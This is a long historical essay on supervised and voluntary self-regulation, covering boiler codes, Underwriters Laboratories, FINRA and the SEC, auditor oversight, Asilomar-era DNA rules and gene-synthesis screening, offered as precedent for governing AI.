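On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion brought down part of the building, which caught fire, and 58 people died. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the boiler had been insured and inspected since 1891. Less than three months before the explosion, a Hartford inspector had examined its interior and pronounced it perfectly safe.

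The cause was probably a crack in a lap joint, where one edge of the rolled plate overlaps the other and rivets hold them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the plate bends slightly each time the pressure rises. A crack can then grow from the hidden surface between the two layers, and an inspector can't see it until it breaks through. Hartford had an interest in calling the defect undetectable, but two state inspectors agreed at the inquest that no known test would find such cracks. Hartford's own staff had reason to take the danger seriously, since an earlier explosion had killed one of its inspectors within about five minutes of his entering the boiler room, according to an *American Machinist* report reprinted in Farm Collector.

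The arithmetic shows why even a pressure test would probably have missed the crack. Engineers estimate the bursting pressure of a boiler's shell as

burst pressure = T · t · E / R

where T is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, and R the radius. The Brockton boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick. If the steel could bear 55,000 psi and the seam was 70 percent as strong as the plate, the shell would burst at about 400 psi. With the usual safety factor of five, it could work at 80 psi.

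A test at one and a half times the working pressure would reach 120 psi. The boiler would fail it only if the crack had destroyed 70 percent of the seam's strength. At 80 percent, the boiler would explode in ordinary use. The test could therefore detect the crack only while the loss was between 70 and 80 percent, and it would miss a crack that grew through that range between annual tests.

The Brockton explosion shows the limit of the argument for using insurers as inspectors. Hartford had a strong financial reason to find the crack, but its inspectors had no instrument that could detect it. The remedy was to stop building large boilers with that kind of joint, and a single insurer could not make every manufacturer do that.

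### From Massachusetts to a national code

ASME had worked on boilers since soon after its founding in 1880. Its first boiler code, in 1884, standardised performance trials so that buyers could compare boilers, but it did not cover how to build them safely.

Massachusetts passed its boiler law in 1907, two years after the Brockton explosion. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) says that ASME helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference". The state had a five-man board write the rules, which the board published in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Ohio passed its own law after a 1910 explosion in Canton killed at least fifteen people.

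Separate state laws gave manufacturers a new problem, because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. In 1911, Meier, then president of ASME, proposed a single code. Invention & Technology notes that the committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board, and that boiler makers, users and government agencies all took part. The established makers stood to gain from rules that cheaper competitors would find expensive to meet. In this case, their commercial interest largely coincided with the public's interest in safety.

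ASME published the 1914 edition in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. It consisted mostly of design standards, the kind an inspector can check most easily. The code specified the quality of the steel and required the manufacturer to test it. It gave the formula for working pressure, with a safety factor of five for new boilers, and set rules for safety valves, gauges and supports. Shells more than 36 inches across needed butt joints along their length, with the edges of the plate meeting and riveted straps covering the seam on both sides. Finished boilers had to pass a water test at one and a half times their working pressure.

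ASME could not compel anyone to follow the code. It became binding when a state or city adopted it or wrote similar rules of its own. California, for example, began drafting its rules in 1914 through a committee of employers and employees, then sought public comments.

An inspector from outside the manufacturer checked each boiler during construction, and inspectors checked it again at intervals once it was in use. Many of these inspectors worked for insurance companies but needed a state's certificate of competence. The arrangement kept the insurers' expertise and their incentive to inspect carefully. The state could also forbid an owner to run a dangerous boiler, a power Hartford had lacked.

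In 1919, Ohio's chief inspector, C. O. Myers, and six colleagues formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that states would accept one another's inspections. Myers called it the "enforcement body" of the ASME committee, and the board gained a seat on that committee in 1921. A manufacturer could now build to one code, have one qualified inspector check the work, and stamp the boiler for sale in every participating state. Brennan estimates in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* that the board eventually registered 90 percent of such equipment made in North America.

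### What made boilers safer

Boiler explosions killed 400 to 500 people a year in the early 1900s. In the whole decade to 2001, the National Board counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels combined. The counting methods differ, but no difference in method could explain so large a fall.

ASME's code deserves some of the credit, though probably less than it usually gets. For every 1,000 boilers they examined inside in November 1889, Hartford's inspectors condemned about 10 and found about 190 dangerous defects. In 1920, the corresponding figures were 3 and 59. One month is a small sample, and Hartford may have changed its standards or its customers. But boilers commonly lasted twenty years or more, so most of those in use in 1920 would have been older than the code, and much of the improvement must have had other causes.

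Better materials and workmanship are a likely source of the improvement in safety. The boiler makers' association had promoted higher standards for steel since 1889, and manufacturers later replaced riveted seams with welded ones, which eliminated the lap joint. The code helped spread good practice that the best firms had already adopted.

Insurance alone can't explain the fall in deaths. Hartford had been inspecting boilers for about forty years when the national death toll reached its early-1900s level. Its inspections may well have protected its customers, and the toll might have been higher without them, but they could not reach the sawmills.

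The law could reach them, and the steamboat figures are the best evidence that legal force matters. They cover a weak law and a strong one on the same rivers, and only the strong one had a measurable effect. The law didn't prevent every failure on land either. In December 1910, a boiler with a faulty pressure gauge exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, killing seventeen people, although a state inspector had approved the boiler that spring.

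The move to electric power complicates all these explanations. The economic historian Warren Devine estimated that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and 78 percent in 1929. A factory that bought its electricity no longer needed a steam engine, so thousands of small boilers disappeared, and trained crews in power stations ran the large ones that replaced them. Deaths would have fallen even if no individual boiler had become safer. But the new power stations worked at several times the old pressures, which would have been reckless with the boilers of 1890. Nobody has separated these causes convincingly, partly because there is no good yearly count of boilers in use.

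### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity brought its own fire risk, and fire insurers responded much as Hartford had. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring for them at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened a small testing laboratory with their support in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. UL published standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers label those that passed. Its inspectors also visited factories, because a manufacturer could otherwise submit a well-made sample and sell something worse.

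The label was voluntary at first, but insurers and local electrical inspectors increasingly expected it, and a manufacturer without it could lose sales.

When UL approved a dangerous product, the fire insurers paid for the losses, whereas Hartford paid the claim itself when it missed a defect. This mattered less while the fire insurers funded UL and could demand better work. But manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' subsidy, which left UL dependent on the firms whose products it judged. Its main reason to be strict was then that its label would lose value if insurers and inspectors stopped trusting it.

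## Stockbrokers and auditors under a public supervisor, 1938 to 2026

American stockbrokers fund the body that judges them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), just as manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can change FINRA's rules and cancel its penalties. FINRA is the best-known case of supervised self-regulation, and several current proposals for AI would copy it. The harm in this industry is lost savings, which are easier to count than injuries but not always easier to notice.

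### Membership, money and supervision

Congress created the SEC in 1934 but left the stock exchanges to discipline their own members. According to the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, who soon became the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. The NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to become FINRA.

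Dealers could stay out of NASD at first, but the act gave them a reason to join by letting NASD forbid its members to offer outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A dealer who left therefore had to trade at the same prices as the public. This partly solved the problem Lenox saw in voluntary schemes, where an offender can escape a fine by leaving. In 1983 Congress went further and required brokers to join a registered exchange or association.

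FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Its budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026). Most of its directors must be independent of the industry. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can bar people from the business for life, but it must rely on the SEC to enforce its penalties in court. In 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's power to approve and rewrite the association's rules and to review its penalties.

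### A rule on day trading

A customer with a margin account borrows from a broker to buy shares and must keep some of their own money in the account to absorb losses. Under FINRA's old rule, a customer who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security within a day) in five business days generally had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. In 2026 FINRA replaced that threshold with a measure of the account's largest shortfall during the day.

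Suppose a customer has $5,000 and buys $30,000 of shares in the morning. If the customer's own money must cover a quarter of the shares' value, the account needs $7,500 and is $2,500 short. The customer sells in the afternoon, so the account looks sound by the close. Under the new rule, the broker must either block the purchase or calculate the shortfall at the end of the day and demand the money. If the customer doesn't cover it within five business days, the broker must deduct the shortfall from its own capital.

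FINRA consulted its members and the public before filing the proposal on 29 December 2025. SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) reports that most commenters on the filing supported the change, including large brokerages and many individual traders who saw the $25,000 threshold as a barrier to people with less money. The association of state securities regulators objected that FINRA had too little evidence, that commission-free trading and social-media promoters had created new dangers for inexperienced investors, and that the rule gave brokers too much discretion.

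FINRA answered in March, and the SEC approved the rule on 14 April, 106 days after the filing. It did so partly because a common calculation would reduce the risk of brokers competing for customers by demanding less margin. The rule took effect on 4 June 2026, though firms that need more time have until 20 October 2027, according to FINRA (2026). Minor rule changes take effect sooner, on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

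That is faster than legislation. But brokers stood to gain from lower compliance costs and more trading, so the SEC's review was the main protection against a rule that favored them over their customers. It is too early to tell whether customers will lose more money under the rule.

### A fraud case from 2015 to 2026

Eric Smith ran a financial firm in Michigan that owned a small brokerage. In 2015, when the parent firm was short of money, he raised $130,000 for it from four investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024), he claimed in his sales documents that the firm had already earned half of a $1 million fee for helping to set up a bank, though nobody had yet applied for the bank's charter. He also left out hundreds of thousands of dollars that the firm owed to earlier investors.

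| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | FINRA carries out a routine examination and receives complaints from investors |
| August 2017 | FINRA's enforcement department files charges |
| January 2019 | A FINRA hearing panel finds against Smith |
| September 2020 | FINRA's appeal council upholds the main penalties |
| October 2020 | Smith appeals to the SEC |
| March 2021 | The SEC receives the last written argument |
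| August 2024 | The SEC upholds the penalties |
| March 2026 | A federal appeals court rejects Smith's challenge |

FINRA's chief hearing officer appoints two panellists from the industry for each case, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. Smith's panel heard evidence for eight days, barred him from working with any FINRA member and ordered him to repay the investors. The SEC then reviewed the evidence without deferring to FINRA.

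FINRA's rules suspend a panel's penalties during an internal appeal, so Smith's bar took effect only in September 2020, almost five years after the last sale. A further appeal to the SEC suspends an order to repay money but not a bar. The SEC's slowness therefore delayed any repayment to investors but didn't keep Smith in business.

Other cases have taken years. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, which spent ten years with FINRA and the SEC, six of them after FINRA's original decision. The alliance campaigns against FINRA's powers, so it has reason to pick an unusually slow case.

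### Whether a private body may punish brokers

Smith argued that FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered with it. The court disagreed because he controlled a firm that had registered. It could not rule on his claim to a jury trial because he had not raised it with the SEC. But in an amended opinion, it said he "may well have been entitled" to one (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).

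A concurring judge in *Eric S. Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (FindLaw) wrote that the history of self-regulation doesn't settle the matter because the early exchanges were clubs whose members chose to accept private discipline. Brokers today have to accept it or leave the business. Compulsory membership stops free riding, but it also weakens the argument that members consented to the rules.

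Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, brought a broader constitutional challenge to FINRA's authority. FINRA had tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure in 2023 after finding more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop certain practices, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the Constitution doesn't let Congress give government power to a private body unless an accountable agency keeps the final say. In November 2024 an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules accordingly. Reviewing expulsions first protects firms from mistaken ones, but it can also keep a dishonest firm in business longer.

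In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed Alpine's remaining claims, largely because FINRA is subordinate to the SEC, and Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). The investor Mark Cuban and several legal groups urged the court in Smith's case to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial*, 2026). In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). So far the courts have left FINRA's powers mostly intact, and have justified this by stressing how much control the SEC has over it.

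### The missing odd eighths

NASD's worst failure concerned Nasdaq, a stock market that it owned and regulated. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer buys shares at one price, sells them at a slightly higher price and keeps the difference, called the spread.

The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. If every dealer quotes only in quarters, the spread between the buying and selling prices can't fall below 25 cents. Buying and then selling 1,000 shares would then cost a customer at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one-eighth.

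Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Christie and Schultz, in a follow-up study with Jeffrey Harris, found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen sharply increased their use of odd eighths almost immediately, and that average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The dealers' costs could hardly have changed that much so quickly, so this is strong evidence that ordinary competition had not produced the old spreads.

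NASD had the same price data as the economists. In August 1996 the SEC reported that NASD had known about the pricing convention for years without taking effective action, and that dealers had too much influence over its work. NASD had been lax with dealers who refused to trade at their own quoted prices or reported trades late, but had energetically pursued small firms whose rapid electronic orders cost those dealers money.

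NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. It separated its regulatory staff from the Nasdaq business, and professional hearing officers began to preside over its disciplinary panels. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

The SEC also made dealers display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own. Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999) found that spreads fell by about 30 percent after these rules took effect in 1997. This is better evidence that the trading rules worked than that NASD's reformed policing did, because the effect of policing is much harder to measure.

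### Madoff's two regulators

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that belonged to NASD and later FINRA. He also managed money for clients, reported trades to them that he had never made, and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist, and the clients had lost well over $15 billion of their own money.

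FINRA regularly inspected the brokerage. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board concluded that inspectors had come across facts they should have asked more about. But the fraud was in the firm's advisory business, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers.

The SEC did have authority over both halves of Madoff's business, and it performed worse. Its inspector general found that it received six substantial complaints from 1992 onwards and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never checked the trades with an independent source. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the central depository, which holds shares on behalf of brokers. He expected them to call the depository and discover the fraud, but they never checked the account.

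The case therefore gives little support to the view that direct public supervision would have succeeded where self-regulation failed. Neither regulator used the independent measurement that was available. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers, as Thomas notes, but the SEC already had good tips, and tips help only if someone follows them up.

Madoff's auditor also escaped inspection. The firm's only active accountant told the accountants' professional institute for years that he did no audits, so the institute never reviewed his work.

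### Accountants who reviewed one another

A company pays the auditor who checks its accounts, although investors most need the check to be strict. From 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants ran a programme in which firms that audited listed companies had another accounting firm review their work every three years. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, monitored the programme. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether auditors were financially independent of their clients, the profession's representatives refused to pay for them.

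Peer review had some value. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms tended to gain clients after a clean review and lose them after a critical one. But no reviewer ever failed one of the largest firms, which had to review one another. The programme also left audits that were the subject of lawsuits to a separate committee, so reviewers missed some of the work most likely to be bad. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Weeks later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which Deloitte had carried out.

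In 2002, Congress replaced the system for overseeing auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies must fund it, so auditors can no longer withhold funding. The board's own staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

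It is hard to tell how public supervision affected audit quality, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the supervisor, also restricted the consulting work auditors could sell to their clients and made executives vouch for their companies' accounts. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the law passed. These firms did lower-quality audits than the firms that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning about possible bankruptcy from the next auditor.

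Lamoreaux (2016) found a better comparison in foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments let the PCAOB inspect local auditors and others refused. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about possible bankruptcy and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls, although the two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of inspections and found that share prices afterwards responded more strongly to unexpected earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. These studies measure signs of careful auditing rather than frauds prevented, but they use different methods and all suggest that inspections improved auditing.

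The new system also has drawbacks. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients paid little attention to PCAOB reports when choosing an auditor. The board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix them, but outsiders learn less about which firms are lagging.

PCAOB inspectors still find many faults, reporting serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The PCAOB picks many risky audits to inspect, so these figures don't describe audits in general. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG also tried to cheat by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworking some of them in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

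The PCAOB's future is uncertain. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work into the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill. Outside a budget bill, abolition would normally need sixty votes in the Senate. The board's chair left that July, and the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members in early 2026. Because the SEC appoints the board's members, it can change how strictly the board inspects auditors without a new law.

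### Investment banks that could leave

The SEC tried a looser arrangement with the largest investment banks. It already supervised their brokerages but not the parent companies, and the European Union was about to require supervision of whole financial groups. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise parent companies that volunteered. In return, the banks could use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

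By late September 2008 none of the five remained an independent investment bank under the programme. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns after it nearly collapsed, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and the other two had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme on 26 September and said recent months had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority from the start.

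Cox's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The SEC's inspector general had reported the day before that SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns's heavy exposure to mortgages and its high borrowing, yet did not make it reduce either. The Government Accountability Office later found that several of the banks had borrowed even more heavily, relative to their capital, in 1998, six years before the rules that critics often blame for letting them borrow more.

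Bear Stearns also met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it ran out of cash. Those requirements were based on the assumption that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but in March 2008 lenders refused to make such loans. Compulsory membership would have kept the bank in the programme but would not have corrected that assumption.

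## Rules made by scientists and DNA suppliers, 1974 to 2026

In 1974, biologists agreed to stop some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt. They had no public agency above them, unlike American stockbrokers, who have had one since the 1930s. Their pause became a precedent for later calls to pace AI development, though the biologists had several advantages that an industry usually lacks.

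Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has cut from one organism and joined to DNA from another. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown how to put such DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which then copies it every time it divides. Biologists liked *E. coli* because it grew easily and, according to *The DNA Dilemma* in Invention & Technology, they knew it better than any other species. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain could in theory carry a dangerous gene into people. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a plan to give it DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents.

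The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a study group, which published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The group admitted that it was relying on judgment, because hardly any data on the hazards existed.

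Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this, but few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and a scientist who broke the pause could get credit for the results only by publishing them. Waiting also required little sacrifice, since the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. A company that can profit from work it keeps secret has much less reason to wait.

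### Containment matched to estimated risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they might have to pay damages if an experiment injured someone, and this seems to have helped them agree. Only a handful voted against the final statement.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the central principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment.

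| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be slight | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Some probability of creating a harmful organism | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps microbes inside the room |
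| High | Harm could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all air and waste |

These physical barriers can fail when people make mistakes, so the scientists also proposed biological ones, using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and carriers of DNA that could not easily move into other bacteria. They said some experiments were too dangerous to do with any containment then available.

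The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after Berg's letter. For one class of weakened *E. coli*, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about 10,000 cells in a spilled litre could still preserve the DNA. NIH therefore required physical barriers as well, and normally limited cultures to ten litres.

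### Who had to obey

NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that broke the guidelines. Universities had to set up biosafety committees to review experiments, and other federal agencies applied the same rules to the research they funded.

Private companies that took no federal money did not have to comply with the NIH guidelines. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to cover them but passed none. NIH later let companies submit their projects for review voluntarily, and many did. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT in 1976 while a panel of residents studied it, then passed an ordinance that bound everyone in the city.

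NIH could cut the funding of scientists who broke its rules, but it relied heavily on them to report themselves. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, but the public learned about it only months later, from *Science*. In a more serious case in 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval. After this was discovered, NIH acted and he lost some of his federal grants.

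NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. The revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and by the early 1980s most work with the standard laboratory strain needed little special containment.

### Why the absence of a disaster proves little

No known epidemic has come from recombinant-DNA research of the kind that the scientists paused, but this may be only weak evidence that the rules worked. Someone in 1976 might have thought there was a 10 percent chance that the experiments were dangerous, and that dangerous experiments without rules had a 50 percent chance of causing a noticeable accident within five years. On those estimates, five years without an accident would have been 95 percent likely with no rules and 100 percent likely with perfect ones, so that record would barely help distinguish perfect rules from useless ones.

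After NIH relaxed the rules, laboratories did far more experiments under much weaker precautions, and still no disaster followed. That suggests the ordinary experiments had never been very dangerous, and direct tests supported this. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

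So the strict rules may have prevented few accidents or none. They were still reasonable when nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. They gave scientists time to measure the danger, and NIH changed them as results came in. The weakness was that most of the people judging the evidence also wanted the experiments to go ahead.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg later defended this by saying that safety was urgent and the meeting had little time. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. But it also meant that the best-known example of scientific restraint did not address deliberate misuse, even though the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to develop weapons using genetic engineering.

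The public had little say either. Journalists could attend the Asilomar meeting but had to hold their stories until it ended, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. In 1978 the government added more people from outside science to NIH's advisory committee and required universities to include outsiders on their biosafety committees. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting as the model for today's NIH guidelines but says its broader implications are still controversial.

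The US government has since taken over some decisions that scientists once made among themselves. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

### Companies that make DNA to order

In the 1970s a scientist had to get DNA from a living organism or a virus. Today a laboratory can send a sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus this way, without starting from live virus.

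Some DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how the American company Blue Heron tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a London address. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, both to prevent misuse and to head off badly designed laws. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

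Suppliers also disagreed about how much checking to pay for. In 2009 a mainly German group proposed that human experts should examine suspicious matches. Two large suppliers proposed automatically comparing orders with a chosen list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The cost of expert review mattered more as DNA got cheaper. If a review costs $50, it adds a tenth to the price of a $500 gene but half to the price of a $100 one. That gives a supplier a reason to skip the review and undercut competitors that still do it.

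Critics objected that the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms already did, and its supporters withdrew it within months. In November 2009 the two supporters and three other suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reproduces the announcement. Members promised to compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public sequence databases. They also had to check customers' identities, keep records, refuse or report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws.

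The consortium's five founders held about 80 percent of the market, according to *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009). Later estimates of its share are often similar. But market share is a poor measure of protection, because a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier.

The consortium, which had 23 members by 2022, also checked suppliers' screening only once. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American research consortium, notes that suppliers had to demonstrate their screening to join but never had to pass another test.

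### A test by outsiders

In 2023 MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers by placing real orders, with the FBI's approval. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2024) told the U.S. Senate that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. According to an opinion article in the DC Journal, 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested shipped it, and only one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

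By subtraction, 24 of the 25 non-members also shipped. The shipping rates were 92 percent for members and 96 percent for non-members, a difference far too small to show that membership helped. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the result provides little evidence about how well members handle more straightforward orders.

The counts also don't show that members broke their promises. A supplier could have followed the protocol and still shipped the order, just as Hartford's inspectors could work carefully at Brockton and miss a crack they had no means of seeing. Auditing compliance with the protocol would not have revealed this problem, which was found only when someone placed an order and saw what arrived.

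EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a further series of purchases that EBRC planned for 2024 and 2025. Other outsiders have tested the screening software directly. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade it in computer tests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. This is a good feedback loop, though suppliers still have to install the fixes.

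Monrad and colleagues (2026), writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets suggest that current screening falls short of those levels.

### From voluntary screening to law

In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government set common screening standards and tie research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. The health department issued it in 2010, and the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the world's first national screening guidance. As late as 2024, no country legally required suppliers to screen orders, according to *Developing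 a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The White House announced a funding condition in April 2024, more than seventeen years after the board proposed one. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of its first stage. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took eighteen months.

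The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also run adversarial tests on suppliers, which should reveal failures that would be missed if suppliers only promised to follow a protocol. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

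This is roughly the method NIH used in 1976, and it has the same gap. Private buyers without federal money don't have to comply, and they carry out an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), that the policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own. NIST's work depends on available funding, so the independent tests may be the policy's weakest part.

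Large suppliers have asked for stricter law. They have a commercial reason to do so, since they already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on rivals that don't. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that the rules could entrench large suppliers because small firms find compliance harder. They suggest that outside screening services and public NIST standards could keep the cost down.

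Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* names the AI executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among the supporters of a June open letter calling for mandatory screening.

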